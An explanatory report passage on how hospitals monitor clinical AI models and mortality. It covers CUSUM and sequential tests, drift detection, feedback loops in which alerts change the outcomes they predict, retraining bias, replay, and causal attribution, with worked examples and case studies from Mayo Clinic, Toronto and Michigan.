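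All these calculations assume that each month's random error is independent of the last. Real hospital data often have autocorrelation, meaning that a bad month tends to follow another bad month, as in a long flu season or a spell of short staffing. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, found that the time needed to detect a trend in environmental data depends strongly on autocorrelation as well as on the size of the noise. For hospitals, if the noise is no larger than before but 30% of each month's deviation carries over into the next, the slope test needs about 29 months instead of 23, and the extra deaths rise from 276 to about 435. An analyst who ignores the autocorrelation will seem to get an answer sooner, but with a false alarm risk of about 15% instead of the nominal 5%.

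### Repeated looks

Analysts will want to check the data before 23 months have passed, but testing every month makes false alarms more likely. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the analyst repeats the test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 25% after twenty. With enough tests, a false alarm is virtually certain.

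Sequential tests set their limits to allow for repeated looks at the data. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running total of the evidence for one hypothesis over another and updates it after every patient. Suppose the first hypothesis is that patients' odds of death are twice as high as predicted, and the second is that patients die at their predicted risk, p. Each death then adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total and each survival subtracts ln(1 + p). For a patient with a 15% risk, a death adds 0.55 and a survival subtracts 0.14. An analyst who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling raises the alarm when the total reaches about 2.89 and concludes that nothing is wrong when it falls to −2.25.

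The score depends on each patient's predicted risk, so the method can adjust for case mix. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* adjusts only for characteristics patients had before surgery, which avoids adjusting for anything the surgeon caused. Keeping a running total of the same scores, and resetting it to zero whenever it would fall below zero, gives a risk-adjusted CUSUM.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the sequential test, with those error rates and set to detect a doubling of the odds, to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The test flagged six of 83 hospital-years, at three hospitals, while the state's public reports had identified five, at two hospitals. The results agree reasonably well, but a test designed to find doubled odds is a poor choice for detecting slow harm. In the twelve-hospital example, a rise from 15.0% to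 16.2% increases the odds of death by only about 10%. At that death rate the total still falls on average, so the test would tend to find nothing wrong. The total would not rise on average towards an alarm until mortality passed about 20%.

Some newer methods remain valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop. They treat testing as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The analyst starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes some of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches c units is at most 1/c, a result the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. An analyst who sounds the alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, even if they check every day indefinitely. In exchange for this guarantee,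 the analyst usually waits longer for a true alarm.

Running many charts at once also produces false alarms. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes a national system, run by Imperial College London, that applies CUSUM charts to 122 diagnoses and procedures at English hospital trusts. The system sets the alarm limit so that each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year. If all 154 trusts had a chart for every diagnosis and procedure, there would still be about 19 false alarms a year. The system raised about 90 alarms a year between 2007 and 2016, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them.

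### Testing the model's predictions

Hospitals can monitor more than deaths. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that current monitoring of clinical AI is mostly manual and sporadic. They propose formal tests, with stated error rates, that compare a sample of patients from before deployment with one from after it.

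The first stage looks for drift in the model's inputs, in how common the outcome is, or in the relation between the two. One way to do this is to calculate a measure of the difference between the samples, then shuffle the patients between them a thousand times. If the shuffled samples rarely differ as much as the real ones, the data have probably changed. The second stage then tests whether the model's performance, M, has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital considers clinically meaningful:

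H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

If it has, the hospital looks for the groups of patients most affected.

The tolerance keeps trivial changes from setting off alarms, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. Suppose a sepsis model caught 60% of cases before deployment and now catches 52%, and the hospital tolerates a drop of five points. The eight-point fall is enough to reject H₀ at the 5% level with 2,000 sepsis patients in each sample, but not with 400. A hospital with the smaller samples could easily mistake the lack of an alarm for evidence that the model is fine.

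Finding out who really had sepsis is expensive, and some outcomes take months to confirm. Dolin and colleagues suggest using quicker substitutes, such as laboratory results or billing codes, but warn that these can also become less reliable over time. Their position paper contains no experiments and lists detecting gradual decline as an open problem. Its tests assume that patients within each sample are independent and come from a stable population, which is hard to reconcile with a model that is steadily getting worse. For slow changes, they recommend CUSUM and similar charts in the appendix, but class them as heuristics.

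A change in the patient population may not harm a model's predictions, so an alarm at every shift would soon become a nuisance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to separate harmless shifts from harmful ones. It needs past cases with known outcomes, the model's predictions, and a stream of new cases whose outcomes become known. For each new case, the method measures how far the prediction was from the outcome and ranks this error among those for past cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The method places imaginary bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and its winnings grow if, for example, unusually large errors keep appearing.

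A second monitor looks only at the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor begins to give more weight to the past cases that most resemble the new ones. If a hospital starts admitting more young adults, for instance, the method compares their errors mainly with those for earlier young adults. There are three main results:

- If only the input monitor reacts, the patients have changed but the model is coping.
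- If both react, the patients have probably become too different from the past cases for reweighting to work.
- If only the main monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a US survey of medical spending, on data about bicycle hire and superconductors, and on images that they gradually corrupted. In one test on the medical survey, they introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases, which set off needless alarms in the ordinary betting method but not in WATCH. When they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, WATCH took an average of 116 cases to detect the change, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks prediction errors directly. The ordinary betting method was just as fast, so the advantage of the reweighting is that it avoids needless alarms. The team later corrected the main theorem, which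 had left out an assumption, but reports that the experiments are unaffected.

These results are encouraging, but the paper's sepsis example uses only synthetic data, and the team leaves trials in real healthcare settings to future work. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that cases are independent, so a flu season alone could set off an alarm. "Harmful" here means harmful to the predictions, not to patients, so an alert that saves lives could set off an alarm by changing the relation between vital signs and death. Causal versions of the CUSUM are designed to address this problem.

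### What an alarm leaves open

In the twelve-hospital example, the CUSUM chart would signal in month fifteen whether the cause was the alert, the patients, working practices or the records. The chart uses only the monthly death rates, which would be the same in each case.

The same ambiguity arises when one AI system checks another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge that assesses other clinical software. Disagreement could rise because the judge, the software or the case mix has changed, so the paper recommends reviewing all three after an alarm. It also warns against simply switching off the judge, which may be blocking unsafe outputs.

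*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that an early alert from England's national system was critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care. But Cecil and colleagues found a median of 15 weeks between a chart crossing its limit and a letter reaching the hospital trust, and investigations that included a review of case notes took a median of a year. At that pace, an alarm in month fifteen would lead to an answer around month thirty, by which time the trend would have caused about 465 extra deaths.

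Cecil and colleagues also examined 154 alerts that the regulator had asked trusts to investigate. The trusts reported problems with care alone in 51 cases, care and coding in 55, coding alone in 22 and an unusual case mix in three. In 17 they found nothing that needed improvement, and the other six had no review or no stated cause. The 106 cases with problems in care don't establish that poor care caused the alerts, because the typical review covered only 24 patients and reviewers might have found something to improve at a hospital that had never had an alert. The trusts thought that failings in care might have affected patients' outcomes in 38 of the 154 cases.

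## When the model changes the outcomes it is judged by

A hospital measures a model's accuracy by comparing each prediction with what happened to the patient. But a sepsis alert is meant to change what happens. A model's output can change treatment, and the treatment can then change the outcome the model predicted. The technical literature calls this feedback performativity.

### A correct alert that counts as a false alarm

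Suppose the alert at the twelve hospitals predicts death, and in one month it flags 250 of the 1,000 sepsis patients. Without the alert, 100 of the flagged patients and 50 of the others would die. Staff treat the flagged patients sooner, which saves 40 of them.

| Patients | Flagged | Without the alert | With the alert | Hospital's verdict on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Die | Die | Correct |
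| 40 | Yes | Die | Survive | False alarm |
| 150 | Yes | Survive | Survive | False alarm |
| 50 | No | Die | Die | Missed death |
| 700 | No | Survive | Survive | Correct |

Of the 250 patients the alert flagged, 100 would have died without it, so it was right 40% of the time, but only 60 died, so the hospitals calculate 24%. The share of deaths that it flagged also seems to drop, from 100 of 150 (67%) to 60 of 110 (55%). Nobody can correct these figures from the records, because the 40 patients the alert saved and the 150 who would have lived anyway are all recorded as flagged, treated and alive.

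If staff gradually come to trust the alert, its accuracy will seem to decline. Suppose staff acting on it save 10 patients in the first month and 40 in the twelfth. The share of alerts that prove correct then falls from 36% to 24%, and a CUSUM chart of accuracy could raise an alarm even though the model is becoming more useful.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

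### Retraining on treated patients

The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data. In the example, the new model would learn that 24% of patients like the 250 die, although 40% would die without early treatment. If the hospitals flag anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, the new model will stop flagging these patients, staff will stop treating them early, and 40 more of every 250 will die.

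*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that changes the outcomes it is judged by to flu vaccination. People get vaccinated because the risk of flu is high. Vaccination lowers the risk, and a naive analyst then concludes that nobody needs the vaccine.

Repeated retraining can make the predictions swing back and forth. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of patients whose risk of a bad outcome is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose that doctors give these patients full treatment when the score is 50%, none when it is 10%, and a proportionate amount in between. The first model correctly scores them at 50%, so doctors treat them fully and 10% have the bad outcome. The retrained model scores them at 10%, so doctors stop treating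 them and the risk returns to 50%. A score of 30% would be stable, because doctors would give half the treatment, which results in a risk of 30%.

Liley and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let h(z) be the risk that results when doctors see a score of z. If higher scores prompt more treatment, h slopes downwards and there is exactly one stable score, where h(z) = z. If a one-point rise in the score near that value lowers the resulting risk by a point or more, successive models end up alternating between two values, unless they start at the stable score. If doctors respond less sharply, the scores can settle. A stable score may still be a poor guide to treatment. At 30%, the model accurately predicts the result of the treatment it prompts, yet these patients get only half of the treatment that would bring their risk down to 10%. The proof assumes that each new model fits only the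 latest data, and fits it perfectly, and that nothing else changes.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), estimated the size of the problem by simulating the use of models on 130,000 real intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a mortality model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged. Retraining the model once after simulated use lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%. The range is wide because the team varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, two things hospitals seldom know in advance.

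One model can also spoil the data for another. When Vaid and colleagues built the mortality model after a kidney injury model had been in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower. A hospital could easily blame that drop on drift in its patients when the other model had caused it. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports the team's advice that hospitals track which patients a model's predictions affected.

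*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) argues that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining homes in on factors in the outcomes that do not depend on the model, even if those factors are weak compared with the model's own influence. This is a reason to doubt that models must collapse when they learn from data they have shaped, but it does not establish that patients do well under the resulting model.

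### Self-fulfilling predictions

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help most.

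To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months if they get radiotherapy and 20 if they don't. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. For a yes-or-no prediction, the AUC is the average of the share of survivals and the share of deaths that the model predicted correctly.

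| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors predicted | Deaths predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.60 |
| Model decides | 60 | 20 | 60 of 80 (75%) | 80 of 120 (67%) | 0.71 |

Withholding a useful treatment from patients expected to do badly leads to twenty more deaths within six months, yet it raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because it measures how well the model separates patients who do well from those who do badly, and withholding the treatment moves the two groups further apart. The sepsis alert brings the groups closer together by saving patients at high risk, so its AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.67.

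Whether a rising AUC is good or bad news therefore depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every case in a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated before the model | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
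|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Those with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Those with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the top row, and the sepsis alert roughly fits the bottom one. The team suggests that successful treatment could explain the kind of low accuracy that a 2021 study found for a widely used sepsis model. If it does, a hospital that withdrew a model because of its low accuracy would lose a benefit.

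The paper's evidence is mathematical, and it does not document a real hospital where this happened. But its numerical experiments produced harmful models with a rising AUC without assuming unusually strong treatment effects. The practice that creates the risk also exists, since doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted risks with actual rates. It would catch the problem at the cancer centre, where the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive. However, the helpful sepsis alert also fails this check, because the patients it flags have a predicted risk of 40% but only 24% of them die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it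 changes nobody's treatment or changes it where treatment makes no difference. Perfect calibration after launch therefore suggests that the model is not affecting outcomes. Outside that setting, it could also be a coincidence, since an alert that saves lives while patients are getting sicker might look well calibrated throughout.

Retraining can entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, they die, and the retrained model lowers its prediction to 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will never learn this from its data, because none of them receive the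 treatment.

### Measuring accuracy despite the feedback

Feng and colleagues examine how a hospital could monitor a model's accuracy when clinicians act on its predictions. Their model predicts a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It gives one risk with a follow-up appointment after five days and another without, and the clinician chooses whether to schedule the appointment. The hospital wants to know how accurate both predictions are for all patients, but for each patient it sees only the outcome of the option the clinician chose.

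The hospital must also decide what counts as getting worse. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria:

- Average accuracy stays above a set level. Accuracy here means the share of patients predicted to return who would do so, and the share predicted not to return who would not. Clinicians know these measures, but the average can hold steady while the model gets worse for one group.
- Accuracy stays above a set level in each of several groups chosen in advance. This can reveal a decline that affects only one group. It takes more data to set the levels, and the hospital has to allow for running several tests at once.
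- The model is not over-confident about any group of patients, meaning that its predictions are not more extreme than the true risks by more than a small tolerance. This is the strictest criterion and the hardest to interpret, because an alarm may concern a very small group, or a model that was over-confident from the start.

In symbols, if f is the predicted risk, p the true risk and δ the tolerance, the over-confidence criterion is

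s × (f − p) ≤ δ

where s is +1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below. With a tolerance of two points, a prediction of 80% for patients whose true risk is 70% breaks the rule, and so does a prediction of 10% when the true risk is 20%. A prediction of 70% when the true risk is 80% does not.

The hospital can collect data by letting clinicians decide as usual who gets follow-up, or by assigning patients at random. If clinicians decide, the patients who go without follow-up are not typical. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to patients who were less likely to get the option they got.

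Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 are frail. Without follow-up, 60% of the frail patients and 40% of the others would return to hospital, or 50% overall. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 40 of the frail patients and 10 of the others. Of the 10 frail patients left without it, 6 return, and of the 40 others, 16 return. The raw return rate among patients without follow-up is therefore 22 out of 50, or 44%, which is lower than the true 50%. Weighting corrects this. Frail patients had a one in five chance of going without follow-up, so each one who did counts as 5 patients. The others had a four in five chance, so each one who did counts as 1.25. The weighted number of returns is 6 × 5 + 16 × 1.25 = 50 out of 100, which matches the true rate.

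The correction depends on two assumptions. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of getting each option. If clinicians arranged follow-up for all the frail patients, there would be no frail patients without follow-up to count, and if they left out only one in fifty, that patient's outcome would have to represent all fifty. A more accurate model makes this problem more likely. Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded information, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how they would fare. It fails if clinicians arrange follow-up for people who seem confused or live alone and nobody records those facts. Nobody can confirm from the data that exchangeability holds. Randomising with known probabilities secures both assumptions.

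The over-confidence check compares each outcome with the prediction for the option the patient actually got, so it needs no weights. When clinicians choose the option, the check still requires exchangeability, but not positivity. The hospital also doesn't have to delay monitoring after launch to learn how clinicians choose.

Feng and colleagues used simulations to test CUSUM charts for all three criteria, with and without randomisation, alongside a naive chart that tracks average accuracy without correcting for feedback. In each of twelve settings, they shifted the true risks by 10 or 20 percentage points after 500 patients, either for patients with follow-up or for those without. The shift affected the whole population, a smaller group that the hospital had chosen in advance to monitor, or a smaller group that it had not chosen.

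The naive chart was the fastest to detect a shift that affected the whole population, but only because feedback had already lowered measured accuracy before the shift. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the charts that corrected for feedback, the over-confidence check was consistently the best at detecting the shift, and its advantage tended to be larger when the shift was smaller or affected fewer patients.

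Randomisation helped only in some settings. It sped up detection when the shift affected patients with follow-up, because clinicians' own choices left few of them. It slowed detection when the shift affected patients without follow-up, because randomising reduced their number. It made little difference to the over-confidence check. Feng and colleagues conclude that running this check on unrandomised data would be reasonable for their example.

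That conclusion is weaker for real hospitals than for simulated ones. The simulated clinicians based their choices only on the model's predictions, so exchangeability held by construction, and the simulations could not show how much an unrecorded reason for treatment would distort the results. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, shows that monitoring can still work without exchangeability if the bias from clinicians' choices stays constant over time, since a constant bias does not look like a change. But the bias would change if clinicians were slowly gaining or losing trust in the model.

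### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output from some patients chosen at random, so that it cannot affect their outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Staff would not calculate the score for women in the hold-out group, who would get the best care available without it. Analysts would then use these women's outcomes to update the model. Patients who had a score but no treatment cannot replace the hold-out group, because clinicians had reasons for not treating them.

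Women in the hold-out group lose the benefit of the score, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without such a group, the score becomes inaccurate for everybody. Under their assumptions, the total cost of using hold-out groups can grow with the two-thirds power of the population, whereas the cost of the alternatives grows at least in proportion to it. For a population eight times larger, the cost can be only about four times larger with hold-out groups, but it is at least eight times larger without them. The argument assumes that letting some patients go without a score is tolerable. The team considers this easier to accept for tooth decay than for a fatal condition, so the argument is least persuasive for conditions like sepsis. Clinicians may also learn how the score behaves and apply its lessons to patients in the hold-out group.

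Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing for feedback before a model exists, by giving patients random predictions and checking whether their outcomes differ. They derive the number of patients needed in each group:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the rates of the outcome under the two predictions, and 3.84 corresponds to the 5% significance level. For death rates of 15% and 25%, N is about 123. For 15.0% and 16.2%, N is about 7,000, and the twelve hospitals would need 14 months to recruit that many for both groups. The chance of detecting the difference would then be about one in two, and raising it to 80% would take about 29 months. Few hospitals would agree to give sepsis patients random predictions for that long. The method also assumes that predictions affect all patients alike, so it could miss an alert that helps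 some patients and harms as many others.

Another remedy is to predict what would happen to each patient under a specified treatment, rather than under whatever care they happen to get. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach where suitable data exist, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it relies on the same untestable assumption about clinicians' reasons for treating as inverse propensity weighting does. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues add that even when a hospital records every treatment, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced the decision. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) lists distinguishing drift from the model's own influence as a problem that still needs research.

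Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend that hospitals also track patients' outcomes and changes in treatment, which would have exposed the harm at the cancer centre. The team acknowledges that outcomes also change for reasons unrelated to the model, so a hospital would still have to rule out the rival explanations. The team prefers a trial that gives only some clinicians access to the model. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

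Accuracy is still worth tracking, because a broken data feed or an unfamiliar disease may well show up there first. But hospitals have to track patient outcomes separately, since either measure can improve while the other gets worse. If nurses at the twelve hospitals gradually stopped responding to the alert, the 40 patients it used to save each month would die. Monthly deaths would rise from 110 to 150, while the share of alerts that prove correct would rise from 24% to 40%. A hospital that also recorded how often staff acted on the alert, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest, would have a good idea of where to look for the cause.

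## Tracing a decline to a part of the system

When a model's predictions become less accurate, the cause may be the software, the data it receives or a change in the patients. Engineers can often tell which by rerunning the software on stored records.

### Replay

In a replay, engineers run the launch version of a model and the current version on two sets of stored cases, one from the launch period and one from recent months. Suppose the sepsis alert caught 60% of sepsis cases at launch and now catches 52%. The table shows the results to expect if a change in the data caused the drop, and the results to expect if an update did.

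| | Version | Launch cases | Recent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data changed | Launch | 60% | 52% |
| | Current | 60% | 52% |
| Update at fault | Launch | 60% | 60% |
| | Current | 52% | 52% |

In the top half, both versions do equally badly on recent cases, so the update made no difference. Perhaps the laboratory has begun filing lactate results under a new code, and the software treats them as missing. Updating the software to recognize the new code would help, but going back to the launch version would not. In the bottom half, the launch version still catches 60% of recent cases, so changes in the patients or the data don't explain the fall. Perhaps the vendor raised the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms.

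Comparing versions is more precise than comparing periods, because both versions score the same patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 117,709 examinations from Norway's breast screening programme. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share barely changed for cancers diagnosed between screening rounds (45.0% and 44.5%), and a single accuracy figure would not have shown this contrast between the two groups.

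If recent cases are the problem, engineers still need to find out whether the patients changed or something between the patient and the model did, such as the imaging equipment or its software. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested three breast ultrasound models on data from the original and updated versions of the imaging software. Two models did better with the updated software and one did worse, its AUC falling from 0.894 to 0.847. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a new scanner can also change clinically important performance measures even when a model's AUC does not fall.

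Running the same patients' data through both the old and the new processing separates the effect of a change in patients from the effect of a change in processing. Ötles, Oh and colleagues did this at the University of Michigan (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021) with a model that predicts *C. difficile*, a gut infection that patients often catch in hospital. The team had tested the model on a research database but ran it on a live feed. After a year of live use, they extracted that year's patients again from the research database.

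| Patients | Data source | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUC fell by 0.011 overall. The change of year raised it by 0.005 and the live feed lowered it by 0.016, so the feed seems to have caused the decline. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome (lower is better), got worse mainly with the change of year. Which change appears responsible depends on the measure the hospital cares about. The fall in AUC was also small enough to be chance.

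Ötles and colleagues then replaced one group of inputs at a time in the live data with values from the research database. Replacing patients' medication history raised the AUC most, from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the year. That gave the engineers a specific part of the feed to repair.

Replay cannot detect a change in what people do with the model's output. If nurses stop responding to the alert, both versions still produce the same scores from the same records. When all four figures in the table match those at launch but more patients are dying, investigators should look at staff, treatment and record-keeping instead.

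Treatment can also bias the replay, because patients saved because of an alert count as false alarms. If staff save 40 patients whom only the current version flags, the replay will make the launch version look better. The Michigan team avoided this problem because clinicians never saw the scores.

### Sharing out a drop among several causes

Often more than one thing has changed, and Butler and colleagues think this is usually the case in healthcare. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for working out how much each change contributed to a drop in performance.

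The investigator first draws a causal graph. In a simple graph for the sepsis alert, arrows run from age to the patient's condition, and from the condition to the blood results and survival. Another arrow runs from the blood results to the values in the record, which also depend on the laboratory's equipment and codes. Each item's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on the items with arrows to it. For an item with no incoming arrows, such as age, the mechanism is its distribution.

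The graph helps prevent one change from being mistaken for several. If patients get older, their blood results and survival will change too, even though only the age mechanism is different. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives a similar example, in which user activity changes only because more of the users are young.

The investigator then switches mechanisms from their old form to their new one and calculates how well the model would perform after each switch. No real dataset has, for example, the new age mix with everything else unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues construct such a dataset by reweighting the old cases. If the share of patients over 75 has grown by half, each old case over 75 counts about 1.5 times.

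Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, and 40% of patients are older. A few years later, 60% are older. A new treatment protocol has also changed how vital signs relate to survival, so the model now misclassifies 30% of older patients.

| Age mix | Relation between vital signs and survival | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 14% |
| New | Old | 16% |
| Old | New | 18% |
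| New | New | 22% |

The error rate rose by 8 points. The new age mix adds 2 points if it switches first (14% to 16%) but 4 if it switches second (18% to 22%), because older patients add more errors once the model is worse at classifying them. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 3 points for the age mix and 5 for the changed relation. With these two factors, it gives the same answer as Kitagawa's formula for splitting a change in death rates.

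For n mechanisms, the share of the drop due to mechanism d is

Attr(d) = (1/n) × Σ [Val(C ∪ {d}) − Val(C)] / (n−1 choose |C|)

Val(C) is the change in performance when only the mechanisms in the set C have switched, |C| is the number of mechanisms in that set, and the sum covers every set that leaves out d. Each additional mechanism doubles the number of sets, so large graphs require approximations.

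The method needs three assumptions that hospitals will often struggle to meet. First, the investigator must know the graph and have data on everything in it. The shares always add up to the whole drop, so if an unrecorded cause such as staffing is responsible, the calculation will assign its effect to something else. Second, each mechanism must be able to change independently of the others. Third, the old data must include every kind of patient in the new data, because reweighting can't make up for missing groups, such as patients with COVID-19 in records from 2019.

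The causal graph can't in general be learned from the data alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input and one outcome. The input causes the outcome in the first version, and the outcome causes the input in the second. The average value of the cause shifts by the same amount in both. The model's error also rises equally, but the rise originates in the input in the first version and in the outcome in the second. Someone who knows how the data arose has to decide which version applies.

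In what they call a proof of concept, the team tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. They removed some older patients from the training data to see whether the method would detect the change. The Brier score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Putting more older patients back into the training data narrowed the gap by 36.6%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only a cause that the researchers had planted, and it compared regions rather than tracking a decline over time.

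Later methods need less prior information. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that Zhang and colleagues' approach requires the true graph. *ShapShift* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only a division of the inputs into a base group and a conditional group. But the review of the field in *ShapShift* finds that methods still either rely on expert knowledge or on assumptions about causes or the form of the shift, or give only a coarse breakdown. If a hospital suspects only a few components, swapping the real ones, as the Michigan team did, is probably easier to trust.

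### Mayo Clinic and Toronto

Mayo Clinic's experience suggests that many faults are mundane. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model that uses 126 inputs to predict which hospital patients need palliative care. Four analysts took turns checking it every Monday and Thursday, usually for five to ten minutes. Their screen compared the last two weeks of inputs and predictions with the training data, and longer-term charts covered the whole period since launch.

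The analysts noticed a gradual fall in tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team fixed the fault by linking the new code to the old input. Most other entries in their error log concern databases, servers and software upgrades.

Faust and colleagues sort errors into infrastructure failures, data shifts with a known cause, data shifts with no known cause, and performance losses. They advise fixing faults in the data supply before retraining. A model retrained while troponin results were disappearing from the data could have learned a false meaning for the missing values.

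The team never built its planned system for collecting outcomes, so it could only infer a loss of performance from changes in the inputs and predictions. The average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which the team considers small in practice. If that means percentage points, the rise is about 3.7 points over two years, which is noticeable for a model whose scores are mostly near zero. Without outcome data, nobody can tell whether predictions rose because more patients needed palliative care or because the model had drifted.

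Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used past records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020 to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks and to simulate its deployment. Their detector tests whether the model's outputs for two groups of patients differ by more than chance, so it doesn't need data on who died.

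The detector found shifts between community and academic hospitals, and among patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals. At one hospital, it also found shifts when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for clots). After both of these shifts, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower. A new code for troponin had disrupted the model at Mayo, but the detector found no shift when two Toronto hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test, so the medical importance of a change is a poor guide to its effect on a model.

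Subasri and colleagues chose the suspected causes in advance and compared patients from before and after each one. This comparison can show that a shift coincided with a change in testing, but it can't rule out other changes at the hospital in the same months. The argument also depends on the dates, and the paper is inconsistent about whether BNP or D-dimer testing changed first.

### When an AI judge does the measuring

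Generative systems have more parts that can change. An AI scribe, which drafts a clinical note from a conversation between doctor and patient, depends on a language model, a prompt and the health record's templates. Because clinicians can't read every note, hospitals may use a second language model as a judge to grade the notes, and the judge can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* cites an audit of three commercial scribes in which a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0% on the same notes.

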